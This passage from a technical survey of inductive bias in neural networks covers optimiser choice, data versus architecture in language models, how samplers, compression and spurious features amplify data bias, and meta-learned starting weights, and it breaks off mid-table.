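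They describe their own small demonstrations as closer to thought experiments. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. It forgot less with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Shampoo, like Muon, is an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix.

Shen and colleagues treat the choice of optimiser mainly as a question of speed. Muon's steps don't shrink as the gradients do, so it progresses quickly early on but tends to overshoot near a solution. They suggest starting pretraining with Muon and switching to AdamW later. The fine-tuning results are a reason to check how this switch affects a model's abilities as well as its loss, although nobody has shown that switching during pretraining does the same harm.

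Some evidence supports the view that optimisers differ mainly in speed. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found a path of low loss between GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon, so the two solutions aren't isolated at that scale. In some comparisons, changing the optimiser also shifts a language model's loss by nearly the same amount on every kind of text. The GPT-2 models of Liu, Wang and Zhang are an exception. Before any fine-tuning, Muon's lead was only 0.036 nats on the pretraining text, but 0.31 on mathematical problems and 0.26 on code.

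The best optimiser for fine-tuning a model depends on the one used before, even among models with similar scores, so it is hard to maintain that optimisers differ only in speed. In large models, speed could still matter more than the differences between the solutions that optimisers find. The experiments with the most dramatic differences use tiny networks, and most comparisons on language models use models much smaller than those developers now train.

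Designing an optimiser for the kind of solutions it finds also requires knowing which properties those solutions should have, and the evidence on this conflicts. Pascanu and colleagues attribute Shampoo's success to compact internal activity, which leaves room for later tasks, while Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's to activity that spreads over more directions.

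## In large language models, does the data matter more than the architecture?

Some people who train large models professionally doubt that the optimiser or the architecture makes much difference in the end. James Betker (2023) put this view most strongly in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that, with enough weights and training time, almost every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". His examples were image generators. In his experience, they all produced the same images, whether they removed noise from a picture step by step or built it up piece by piece, and whether they used convolutions or a Transformer. He concluded that a model's behaviour depends only on its dataset.

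Betker gave no measurements, and the claim is false if taken literally. A language model that processes each token separately, with no attention or other link between positions, can learn only bigram statistics. This is true whatever its size and however much text it trains on, because more data can't remove a restriction bias.

Betker later narrowed the claim in an online discussion of the post, saying that he had meant networks with the same basic components and that "behaviour" referred to their typical responses. He would bet that a Transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text to the same benchmark score give nearly identical responses on average, while two Transformers trained on different text do not. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer's attention has access to every earlier token.

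In *Learned Structures* (2024), Betker added that a few kinds of architectural change do help at every scale. Some keep training numerically stable, and others give parts of the data new ways to interact, as attention does for tokens. He suspects, without proof, that such structures are almost useless early in training and start to help once the network has learned the simplest patterns.

The narrower claim is worth testing, but matching two models on a benchmark score already ensures that they agree to some extent, so a fair test has to compare them on something else.

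### The precedent in computer vision

Computer vision was the first field in which data seemed to replace architectural bias. The filters of a convolutional network treat neighbouring pixels as related from the start. A vision Transformer cuts the image into patches, treats them like tokens and must learn from examples how they relate. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the original comparison between vision Transformers and ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The Transformers needed a large pretraining dataset to do well, but overtook the ResNets as the dataset grew.

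The team that built the vision Transformer concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive biases". According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later work on both convolutional networks and Transformers weakened this conclusion. ResNets reached similar accuracy when trained with modern methods, so part of the Transformers' lead came from the training recipe. Another team set out to train vision Transformers well without a huge dataset, partly by having them imitate a convolutional network.

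The multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, is even less structured. The doctoral thesis *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these networks can perform surprisingly well with enough scale, though this does not mean that they match more structured designs.

Since then, neither convolutions nor attention has proved clearly better. Pinto, Torr and Dokania found in *An impartial take to the CNN vs transformer robustness contest* that modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt can be as robust as Transformers to changes in the data, and sometimes more so. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025), which reuses image networks to classify time series, a large ConvNeXt scored 82.1% and a large vision Transformer 81.6%.

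Architecture can also matter more than pretraining on data from the right domain. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) compares networks for spotting changes between satellite photographs. ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional, did better after pretraining on ordinary web images than vision Transformers did after pretraining on satellite images. This is one narrow task, so the result doesn't rank the two designs in general.

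### Loss-to-loss curves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how much each choice matters in language models. They took saved copies of a model from throughout its training, measured each copy's loss on two datasets and plotted one loss against the other. Both losses fall as training goes on, so the copies trace out a loss-to-loss curve, which roughly follows

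L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model can reach on them after training on the given text, and K and κ are fitted constants.

If two architectures lie on the same curve and have equal losses on the first dataset, they also have equal losses on the second, even if one needs ten times the compute to reach those losses. The method therefore separates what a model learns from how fast it learns, which comparisons at a fixed training budget can't do.

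The study used more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokeniser or replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba moved it only slightly. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect. The study compares settings of AdamW rather than different optimisers, because plain Adam mostly failed to converge in its setup.

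The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after about eight billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for its educational value, C4 is general web text, and the Pile mixes many kinds of source. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers to test questions. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects.

| Training text | Model | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on five tests | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
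|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 5.96 | 4.46 |

Switching Llama's training text from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raises its average test loss by 0.74, while switching from Llama to Mamba changes the loss by at most 0.16. By this measure, data looks nearly five times as important as architecture.

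But MMLU alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the 0.74. This makes sense, since a model can't know facts that its training text leaves out, whatever its architecture. On the other four tests, the lead of data over architecture is much smaller and less consistent. The switch to C4 raises Llama's average loss by about 0.16, while the switch from Llama to Mamba on FineWeb-Edu lowers the average loss by 0.17. For Mamba, the change of data still matters more, at about 0.36.

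Longer training of one model doesn't explain the gap between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu, because both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset. A slightly smaller pair of models shows a similar gap of 0.18. With C4 or the Pile, the gap at the larger size is at most 0.03, so the effect of the architecture depends on the data.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that, given the range of designs they covered, it is hard to argue that others would change the curves much. This seems too strong, because Llama, GPT and Mamba all came out of years in which engineers dropped designs that predicted text badly. One group of models from elsewhere also fell noticeably off the team's curves. The team suspects, but didn't test, that this is because those models use the same weights for input embeddings and output predictions.

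Different architectures also seem to go through similar stages during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared a Transformer, a Mamba model and a modern recurrent network, each trained with six random seeds on the same batches in the same order. The stages were consistent across architectures, but they were also consistent across training data, so this similarity is no reason to think that data matters more.

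### A nearly constant gap

Two models could have the same average loss and still do well on different tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, looked for such differences. Relative generalisation invariance holds between two models if, for any two held-out tokens d and d′,

L₁(d) − L₁(d′) = L₂(d) − L₂(d′)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two models. This is equivalent to a constant gap. If the first model has losses of 2.00 and 5.00 on two tokens and the second has a loss of 1.93 on the first token, its loss on the second must be 4.93.

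The team trained GPT-style models with 124 million parameters using six optimisers: Adam, Adam-mini, Lion, Muon, Soap and Scion. All the models started from the same weights and read the same batches of web text. After 10,000 steps, the researchers divided about 21 million held-out tokens into batches of 1,024 and compared the losses under Adam and Muon on each batch. Muon's loss was consistently about 0.07 lower than Adam's, though the average losses the team reports for that step differ by only 0.04 to 0.05. The same pattern held for Adam and Muon in models with 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion parameters.

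To score the agreement, the researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient,

r = 2 Cov(L₁, L₂) / (Var(L₁) + Var(L₂))

which equals 1 if the two sets of losses differ only by a constant. Every optimiser scored above 0.95 against Adam after about 2,000 steps, even in the worst of ten random seeds. This is notable because Muon weakens the preference for simple solutions in small networks, and nothing comparable showed up here.

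Models also agreed after moderate changes to their architecture. These changes were a different way of encoding word order, attention limited to a sliding window of recent tokens, and a different function inside each neuron. Models with hidden layers 768 and 384 units wide agreed, but a model 64 units wide did not agree with the widest one. Betker's condition that the models be large enough therefore matters.

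Changing the training text had a much larger effect. When one model trained on web text and the other on arXiv papers or computer code, the score stayed below 0.95 throughout, even though both used the same optimiser and architecture. When the other model trained on C4, which is closer to the original web text, the score rose fairly high before falling again.

The agreement doesn't come from similar weights. When Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with Adam and Muon at the same validation loss, the cosine similarity of their weights (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) had fallen to 0.38 by the last comparison. The models' internal activity also became less similar during training.

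Even so, the models may represent the same things. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) recounts a 2015 finding that separately trained networks can represent the same information but spread it differently across their neurons. To account for this, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) splits the activity of a state-space model and a Transformer into separate features before comparing them. Only 0.02% of the features diverged. In vision, however, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* reports striking differences in internal structure between networks with comparable accuracy.

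### Do averages hide the rare cases?

Some of this agreement probably comes from the text itself. Any competent model will have low loss on the word after "the United States of" and high loss on the word after "her surname was", so two models would have similar patterns of loss even if their biases differed.

Zhang and colleagues rejected this explanation. They trained a model on one held-out example at a time, drove the loss almost to zero, and argued from this that no token is difficult in itself. But the experiment only shows that a model can memorise any token. If a sentence reports the result of a fair coin toss, a good model that hasn't seen the sentence has a loss of 0.69 nats on the result. Training on that sentence brings the loss near zero, even though the toss was unpredictable.

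Their test on random tokens fits the explanation that models agree because some tokens are easier to predict than others. Every token in a random sequence is equally unpredictable, and the models showed no clear agreement. Models trained on web text also agreed less on arXiv papers and code than on web text. Liu, Wang and Zhang's GPT-2 models fit this pattern, since Muon's lead over AdamW was much larger on mathematics and code than on the pretraining text.

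Averaging over batches hides rare errors almost completely. If one model's loss is 5 nats higher on a single token, the average over its batch of 1,024 rises by only about 0.005 nats. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on about five million single tokens, and the agreement held. This addresses the objection, but only partly, because a situation that arises once in a million tokens would come up only about five times in that sample.

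The standard for agreement is also loose. The second measure is roughly the variance of the gap between two models divided by the variance of their losses, and the threshold is 0.05. Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats. For a pair of models that barely meets the threshold, the gap would have a standard deviation of 3 × √0.05, or 0.67 nats, which is nearly ten times the average gap of 0.07. "Nearly constant" therefore means that the gap varies little compared with the difficulty of tokens, which varies a great deal.

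Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at rare tokens directly. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions of Transformers of the same size that differed only in their random seed, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The predictions first converged as the models learned how common each word is, then diverged as the models started to use context, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, which supports Betker's view that convergence requires scale.

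On infrequent tokens, though, the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. They disagreed little at the start because untrained models all spread their probability almost evenly. Still, the trained models shared a dataset, an architecture and an optimiser, yet made different predictions about these tokens, so the data alone did not determine those predictions. Models with different architectures would presumably disagree at least as much, although the study didn't compare any.

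### Changing the architecture to suit the task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard Transformer is the best design for a given task. Most of a Transformer's operations are linear. The exceptions include the fixed function in each neuron and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The team replaced these with adjustable curves made of straight segments, called splines.

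They first trained several networks with different random seeds together, all sharing the same splines. They fitted the weights to one part of the data and the splines to another, so that the splines wouldn't just compensate for particular weights. They then froze the splines and trained a new network from scratch in the ordinary way. Any improvement in the new network therefore comes from the architecture, although the team had used data from the task to design it.

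On algorithmic tasks, the modified Transformer learned two to three times faster than the standard one, both at adding four-digit numbers and at working out short nested sums in modular arithmetic. The standard Transformer fitted the training data for the nested sums perfectly but still made mistakes on new examples, and the modification corrected this. The training data fitted both a right rule and a wrong one, and a small change in the architecture determined which one the network learned.

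These designs were specialised. A network with splines tuned for one algorithmic task often did worse than a standard Transformer on another.

The gains were much smaller on language. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy at predicting the next token in simple children's stories.

| Layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
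| 2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.4 |

The gains were larger early in training, and relatively larger for code than for ordinary language. Splines tuned on one text dataset worked about equally well on the others. All the networks were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that such effects may vanish with more data. Greater width alone doesn't seem to remove these effects, since the widest networks gained most.

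The small gains on language are weak evidence that architecture matters little there, because we would also expect them if engineers had already tuned the Transformer to language. Teney and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They describe the standard design as close to the best among similar designs for language, but far from the best for algorithmic tasks. If they are right, the architecture has a strong bias that suits text.

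Hill (2024), in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, offers another reason why Transformers do well on language. Most words depend on others close by, usually one or two words away. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, favour these short links. In his view, Transformers have no such preference, yet they perform better. He suggests that a model doesn't need a built-in bias towards common patterns because it sees so many examples of them, and that such a bias makes rare patterns harder to learn. He assumes that most of the Transformers' advantage comes from rare sentences with long-distance links. If so, the average loss is a poor measure of the effect of architecture.

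### Longer inputs and favoured positions

Inputs can differ from a model's training data in length. For one task, Teney and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. The standard Transformer failed completely on lengths it hadn't seen. Adding ALiBi, a method that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, gave it some accuracy on slightly longer sequences. Splines tuned on lengths of up to 15 improved accuracy further but didn't solve the problem.

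Zhang and colleagues also tested ALiBi, which left the pattern of losses almost unchanged on ordinary web text. The same architectural choice can therefore be hard to detect on familiar text but make a clear difference on longer inputs.

State-space models have a harder limit, because their memory has a fixed size. A random sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 15.6 bits per token, so a memory of a million bits can't hold more than about 64,000 such tokens. A Transformer keeps every token in its context window available. Jelassi and colleagues argue on the Kempner Institute blog (2024) that Transformers copy better than state-space models. Ordinary text seldom requires copying long random strings exactly, which may be why Llama and Mamba have such similar loss curves.

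Transformers also give more weight to some positions in the context than others, and part of this bias exists before training. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose there are three tokens and two attention layers, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final signal at the third position, ignoring the rest of the network.

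| Token | Attention alone | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 32% |
| Second | 28% | 24% |
| Third | 11% | 44% |

The first token has more influence because it feeds into every later position, and those positions pass it on. Residual connections increase the last token's influence by preserving each position's own signal. Together, these two effects leave tokens in the middle with the least influence, even before the network has been trained on any data.

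Trained weights can override this pattern, but Haris and colleagues found that the first and last tokens also had the most influence in trained models, which fits the calculation. Some of that influence may come from the text, since the most recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. Hill's claim that Transformers have no bias about distance is too simple, because ALiBi builds in a preference for nearby tokens and even equal attention favours some positions.

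### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence supports a limited claim about architectures in which each position can use the text before it. If they are wide enough and are trained on the same data to the same loss, they will have similar average losses on more text of the same kind, and similar patterns of easy and hard tokens.

The claim that data matters more than architecture applies to preference bias where data is plentiful. Billions of examples can override a soft preference about how common phrases continue. They cannot remove a restriction such as a fixed memory, and they have little effect on preferences about inputs that the training text hardly covers. A Transformer and a Mamba model could agree almost perfectly on web text overall and still differ on a rarely covered topic such as farriers.

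Whether data matters more also depends on which changes we compare. Switching from web text to computer code changes the data much more drastically than switching between two successful language architectures changes the design. Removing the links between tokens would be a drastic change of design, and no choice of text would make up for it. An engineer choosing among today's standard designs can probably improve average performance more by changing the data, but the architecture may be the better place to start for arithmetic or for inputs longer than those in training.

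## How does biased data differ from the bias of the model and the algorithm, and how do they combine?

Training data can misrepresent the world or the behaviour engineers want, even when it determines most of what a model does. This data bias has several causes, which need different fixes.

Sampling bias means that the data contain too many of some cases and too few of others. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in Dolma, the open text collection used to train the language model OLMo 7B. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were rarer in the text than in the US workforce.

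Label bias comes from the people who label the data. If supervisors rate the same work lower when a woman did it, a network trained on their ratings learns to do the same, and adding more ratings from those supervisors won't correct it. Historical bias can exist even in accurate data. A company that refused to hire women for decades has correct records of hiring men, but it may not want a model that continues the practice.

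In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) review 415 papers and complain that researchers often confuse two forms of unfair results, though a model can have either without the other. A face-recognition system may make more mistakes on one group, probably because it was trained on too few examples of that group. A loan model may instead approve one group more often, probably because group and outcome were correlated in its training data.

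Researchers can test whether the data, the architecture or the training procedure causes a behaviour by changing one and holding the others fixed. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to tell which of three huge image collections a picture came from. Their standard network was right about 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Four other architectures scored between 77.8% and 83.8%, and even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. When the "collections" were random samples from a single collection, the networks could only memorise. The signal therefore came from the data, since it appeared with every architecture tested and disappeared when the collections no longer differed.

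### The "data problem" dispute

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that design choices can also create or worsen unfairness, which the common summary "bias in, bias out" leaves out. One example is the length of training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Another example is differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise so that nobody can recover one person's data from the model. This can reduce accuracy most for small groups, because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

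Design choices such as early stopping do harm mostly because the data are uneven. If every group had equally many and equally clear examples, there would be no rare group for early stopping to hurt. But the design still matters, because real data are never that even, and two designs trained on the same uneven data can treat a small group very differently.

Resnik partly disagrees with both sides. He argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is, whatever its architecture. To predict human text well, a model has to capture much of what produced the text, including people's prejudices. The training loss gives it no way to separate those prejudices from the meanings of words, as in his example of the nurse.

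Resnik doesn't expect later training to solve the problem. When engineers train a model on human preferences, they normally penalise it for moving too far from its pretrained version, because otherwise it may produce gibberish that scores well. The penalty preserves prejudices along with useful knowledge. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice based on dialect.

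Resnik's definition of harmful bias compares a model's outputs with those it would give if it couldn't use unacceptable information, such as a person's gender. (His formula takes the reciprocal of the difference, so a model that ignored gender completely would count as infinitely biased. This is presumably a slip.)

The most serious objection is that a model might learn the distinctions from text after all. Resnik admits he has no proof that it can't, but thinks anyone who claims it can needs to do more than ask the model questions to show it. Critics also asked him for evidence of real harm. He found surprisingly few systematic studies outside the laboratory, and answered that in most other industries evidence of potential harm is enough to justify caution.

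Resnik's argument shows that low loss doesn't guarantee fairness. It is less convincing as a proof that harmful bias is inevitable, because it assumes that engineers train one general-purpose model on a huge amount of largely unselected human text. Resnik accepts that his conclusion might change if they selected the text or added other kinds of evidence, so his argument is partly about data. It also can't be used to predict how biased a given model will be, and models often differ from their training text in ways that researchers can measure.

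### Amplification

Suppose a model has correctly learned the 70–30 split between "she" and "he" in the nurse example. A separate program, the sampler, uses these probabilities to choose a word. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" every time. Many samplers have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

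| Sampler setting | Share of "she" |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 70% |
| T = 0.7 | 77% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% |
| T = 0.2 | 99% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

The sampler acts after training, so this amplification belongs to neither the data nor the model's inductive bias.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured an early case of photo-labeling systems amplifying the gender bias in their training data. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's predictions. The gender imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had at least 70% of the training pictures. The system output its highest-scoring combination of activity and people, so when a picture was unclear, it tended to choose the pairing that was more common in training.

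The same thing happens in decision models, language models that pick from a list of options. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, asked six of them who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender. Cloudflare's model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. On ambiguous questions from a stereotype test, Perplexity's model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 65% and chose that person in 81% of the answers that named someone.

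The makers advise acting only on confident answers. Doing so removed many of the biased answers, but the stereotyped share of those that remained rose in three models. It rose from 76% to 85% in two of them, and from 81% to 100% in Perplexity's, where only 16 answers were left. It fell slightly in a fourth model.

A sampler can reverse a model's preference. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Before writing a story about a manager, one of these models, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to the manager being a woman. But with its default sampler, only 21% of the stories had a female manager.

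The default sampler affects the gender of characters in two ways. It proposes a word for every blank, keeps the most probable proposals and redraws the rest later, so an unlikely pronoun is less likely to survive. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, which would turn a 40% option into a 22% one. This effect can't explain the result for managers, because women were the likelier option there. But the sampler also fills in the most predictable blanks first, and in LLaDA this tends to produce text that suggests a man before any pronoun appears. On prompts where the model was evenly split, men were 55% of the main characters when the sampler kept one token per step and 80% when it kept four.

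In ordinary language models, the choice of sampler sometimes seems to matter less. In stories by Qwen, for example, always picking the most likely word raised women's share of the main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. These percentages are averages over 60 occupations, so they could hide opposite shifts in occupations such as nursing and carpentry.

Thaler and colleagues found amplification that the sampler doesn't explain. Gender splits within occupations were on average 25 percentage points from even in Dolma, the training data (equivalent to 75–25), and 35 points from even in the output of OLMo 7B (85–15). Changing the prompts' wording and the sampler's settings made little difference, even when the sampler drew words from the model's unaltered probabilities. Inductive bias might be the cause, for example if the model applies a broad rule about manual trades to occupations it has seldom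 seen. Some of the gap may also come from the measurement, because the team discarded outputs that used both male and female words, which can make an uneven split look more uneven.

### Spurious features and small groups

Simplicity bias can also worsen the effect of uneven data. If an easy feature predicts the label for most training examples, a network that learns simple or strong patterns first will start with it. The network then has few errors left from which to learn the harder, more reliable feature. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, a network trained with SGD came to rely on the pixel when it was bright.

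Making the network larger can strengthen its reliance on a spurious feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on two sets of images in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, the network had to tell whether a celebrity was blonde, and gender was a spurious feature because few of the blonde people were men. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background was a spurious feature because most of the water birds appeared against water. The team gave every group equal total weight in the loss, then varied the size of the network. The table shows the error on whichever group did worst.

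| Images | Network | Training error, worst group | Test error, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every example | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as the networks grew, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have chosen the networks that did worst on the small groups. Without the equal weighting, the worst group did badly at every size.

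Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the background matches the bird in 900 of 1,000 photographs. A network that classifies by the background has to memorise the other 100. If the bird itself is hard to make out in a fifth of the photographs, a network that classifies by the bird has to memorise 200. A large network can do either, so it uses the background, which requires less memorising. A small network can't memorise the 100 exceptions, and getting them wrong raises the loss sharply because they are given extra weight, so it has to use the bird.

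In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger networks did better on the worst group when the team either replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. The harm therefore required both uneven data and a large network. Because removing either would have prevented all of it, it is hard to say what share of the harm is due to the data.

The bird example also shows why giving rare examples more weight fails in large networks. The network must still memorise the same number of photographs. If we instead discard 800 of the 900 matching photographs, a network that judges by the background must memorise 100 of the remaining 200, while one that judges by the bird must memorise only 40. In the real experiments, discarding most of the majority group worked much better than reweighting. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained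 on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

Soudry and colleagues' result about maximum margins supports the same conclusion. An example's loss shrinks roughly as e^−m, where m is its margin, so multiplying the loss by nine is the same as reducing the margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. That fixed reduction matters less as the margins grow.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The explanation requires a network that fits every training example, which fine-tuning may come close to but pretraining normally doesn't. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned Salamandra models relied less on the majority answer in a sentiment task with four worked examples in the prompt. But the models' weights didn't change during this test, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size during training.

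### Compression

Engineers often compress a trained model to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero. Quantisation rounds weights so that each takes fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can have only 16 different values.

Both methods can damage performance on rare cases without changing the average much. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the test examples, and compression raises the error on that group from 10% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the overall error rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which most engineers would accept.

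Rounding may also harm performance on rare cases first. It slightly changes nearly every weight, and in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment small random changes to the weights mostly damaged fine detail. Exceptions to a general rule are a kind of fine detail. Rounding can also reverse close decisions, such as a choice between options at 51% and 49%, by slightly changing the probabilities. Havinga cites Hua and colleagues (2026), who found that four-bit quantisation flipped individual answers to questions about bias. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score, so a compressed model should be tested separately, example by example.

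### Matching the remedy to the cause

*Bias in the Machine?* describes two conditions that Hooker sets for correcting bias by improving the data. Engineers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and they need complete and reliable labels for those attributes. Both conditions are rare in practice, and a model may still infer a missing attribute from others, such as ethnicity from a postcode.

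Further training on more balanced data has partly reduced bias. Thaler and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 7B's average score from 0.35 to 0.21. The fine-tuning data still favoured men, by 61% to 39%, but less than the pretraining data did. After subsequent training on preferences, the score rose to 0.25, and the model over-represented women in most occupations.

The balance of the data doesn't fully explain such shifts. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through three stages of further training and asked it for stories about workers whose gender wasn't stated. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would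 take a model from writing about a woman 30% of the time to 57%. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the first stage's data, and the tested occupations appeared in that data mostly with men.

OLMo 3 still wrote about far fewer female carpenters than female secretaries, so the training seems to have raised women's share in almost every occupation without removing the stereotyped differences between occupations. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar excess of women in ten language models. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of 106 occupations, while men reached that share for only five. Both OLMo studies had to prompt the pretrained model differently from the later versions, which may account for some of the change.

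Engineers can also change the objective. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), training with an ordinary reward model made two language models' answers longer and added bold text and paragraph breaks. A corrected reward model largely avoided this. That is encouraging for biases that engineers can identify and measure, but prejudice is much harder to detect than a preference for bold text. Resnik wants a deeper change, in which models store a word's stable meaning separately from what happens to be true of the people it describes. He offers this as a direction for research and has no working system.

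Switching optimisers is harder to recommend, because the choice between SGD and Muon depends on the strength of the spurious feature, which an engineer may not know.

Amplification by the sampler has the most direct remedies. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their systems' predictions so that the overall gender ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut amplification by 40.5% on one task and 47.5% on the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. Che and colleagues made the sampler choose the main character's pronoun before generating the rest of the story. When they set a target of equal numbers of men and women, the results were within 1.4 percentage points of it in both models, and the stories became more fluent. *BiasFilter* (2025), which filters text as a model generates it, also reduced measured bias, even in commercial models with private weights.

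Sometimes adding an option not to choose is enough. When Havinga added "can't tell" to the options, four of the six decision models chose it for every phrase with no hint of the child's gender, and Perplexity's model chose it for 92% of them. None of these methods changes what the model has learned. If Che and colleagues' sampler uses LLaDA's probabilities instead of an equal split, the stories still reflect the occupational stereotypes in those probabilities.

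## Can pretraining give a model the inductive bias its architecture lacks?

What a model has already learned affects what it learns next. After training, the two-weight model predicts 1 for the input (1, 0) if gradient descent started from weights (0, 0), but 4.2 if it started from (4, 0). If training on an earlier task produced the weights (4, 0), that task's data still affect the prediction, although they no longer appear in the loss.

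Starting weights act somewhat like a Bayesian prior, since they help decide among the solutions that fit the new data. Random starting weights make many architectures favour simple functions. Pretrained weights can favour a much more specific kind of function, and might make up for an unsuitable architecture.

### Learning where to start

Meta-learning can find starting weights from which new tasks are easy to learn. A copy of the network trains briefly on one task, and its error on held-out examples of that task determines how the starting weights change. This repeats for thousands of tasks.

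Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used this method to compare architectures. In their version, the copy takes a single step:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here θ holds the starting weights, α holds a separate step size for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Meta-learning tunes θ and α. The team prepared 430 models this way, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers. They also trained the same architectures from random weights with AdamW.

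One task was to learn a rule about 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. The networks received the objects either as pictures or as strings of bits. After ten examples, the accuracy of networks that started from random weights ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and the format. With meta-learned weights, it ranged only from 93.5% to 94.7%. The gap also shrank relative to the number of errors, so higher scores alone don't explain the change. The worst combination made 1.6 times as many errors as the best with random starting weights, and 1.2 times as many with meta-learned weights.

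In a harder task, the networks saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters and had to classify new examples of them. Random guessing would score 5%.

| Architecture | Random weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
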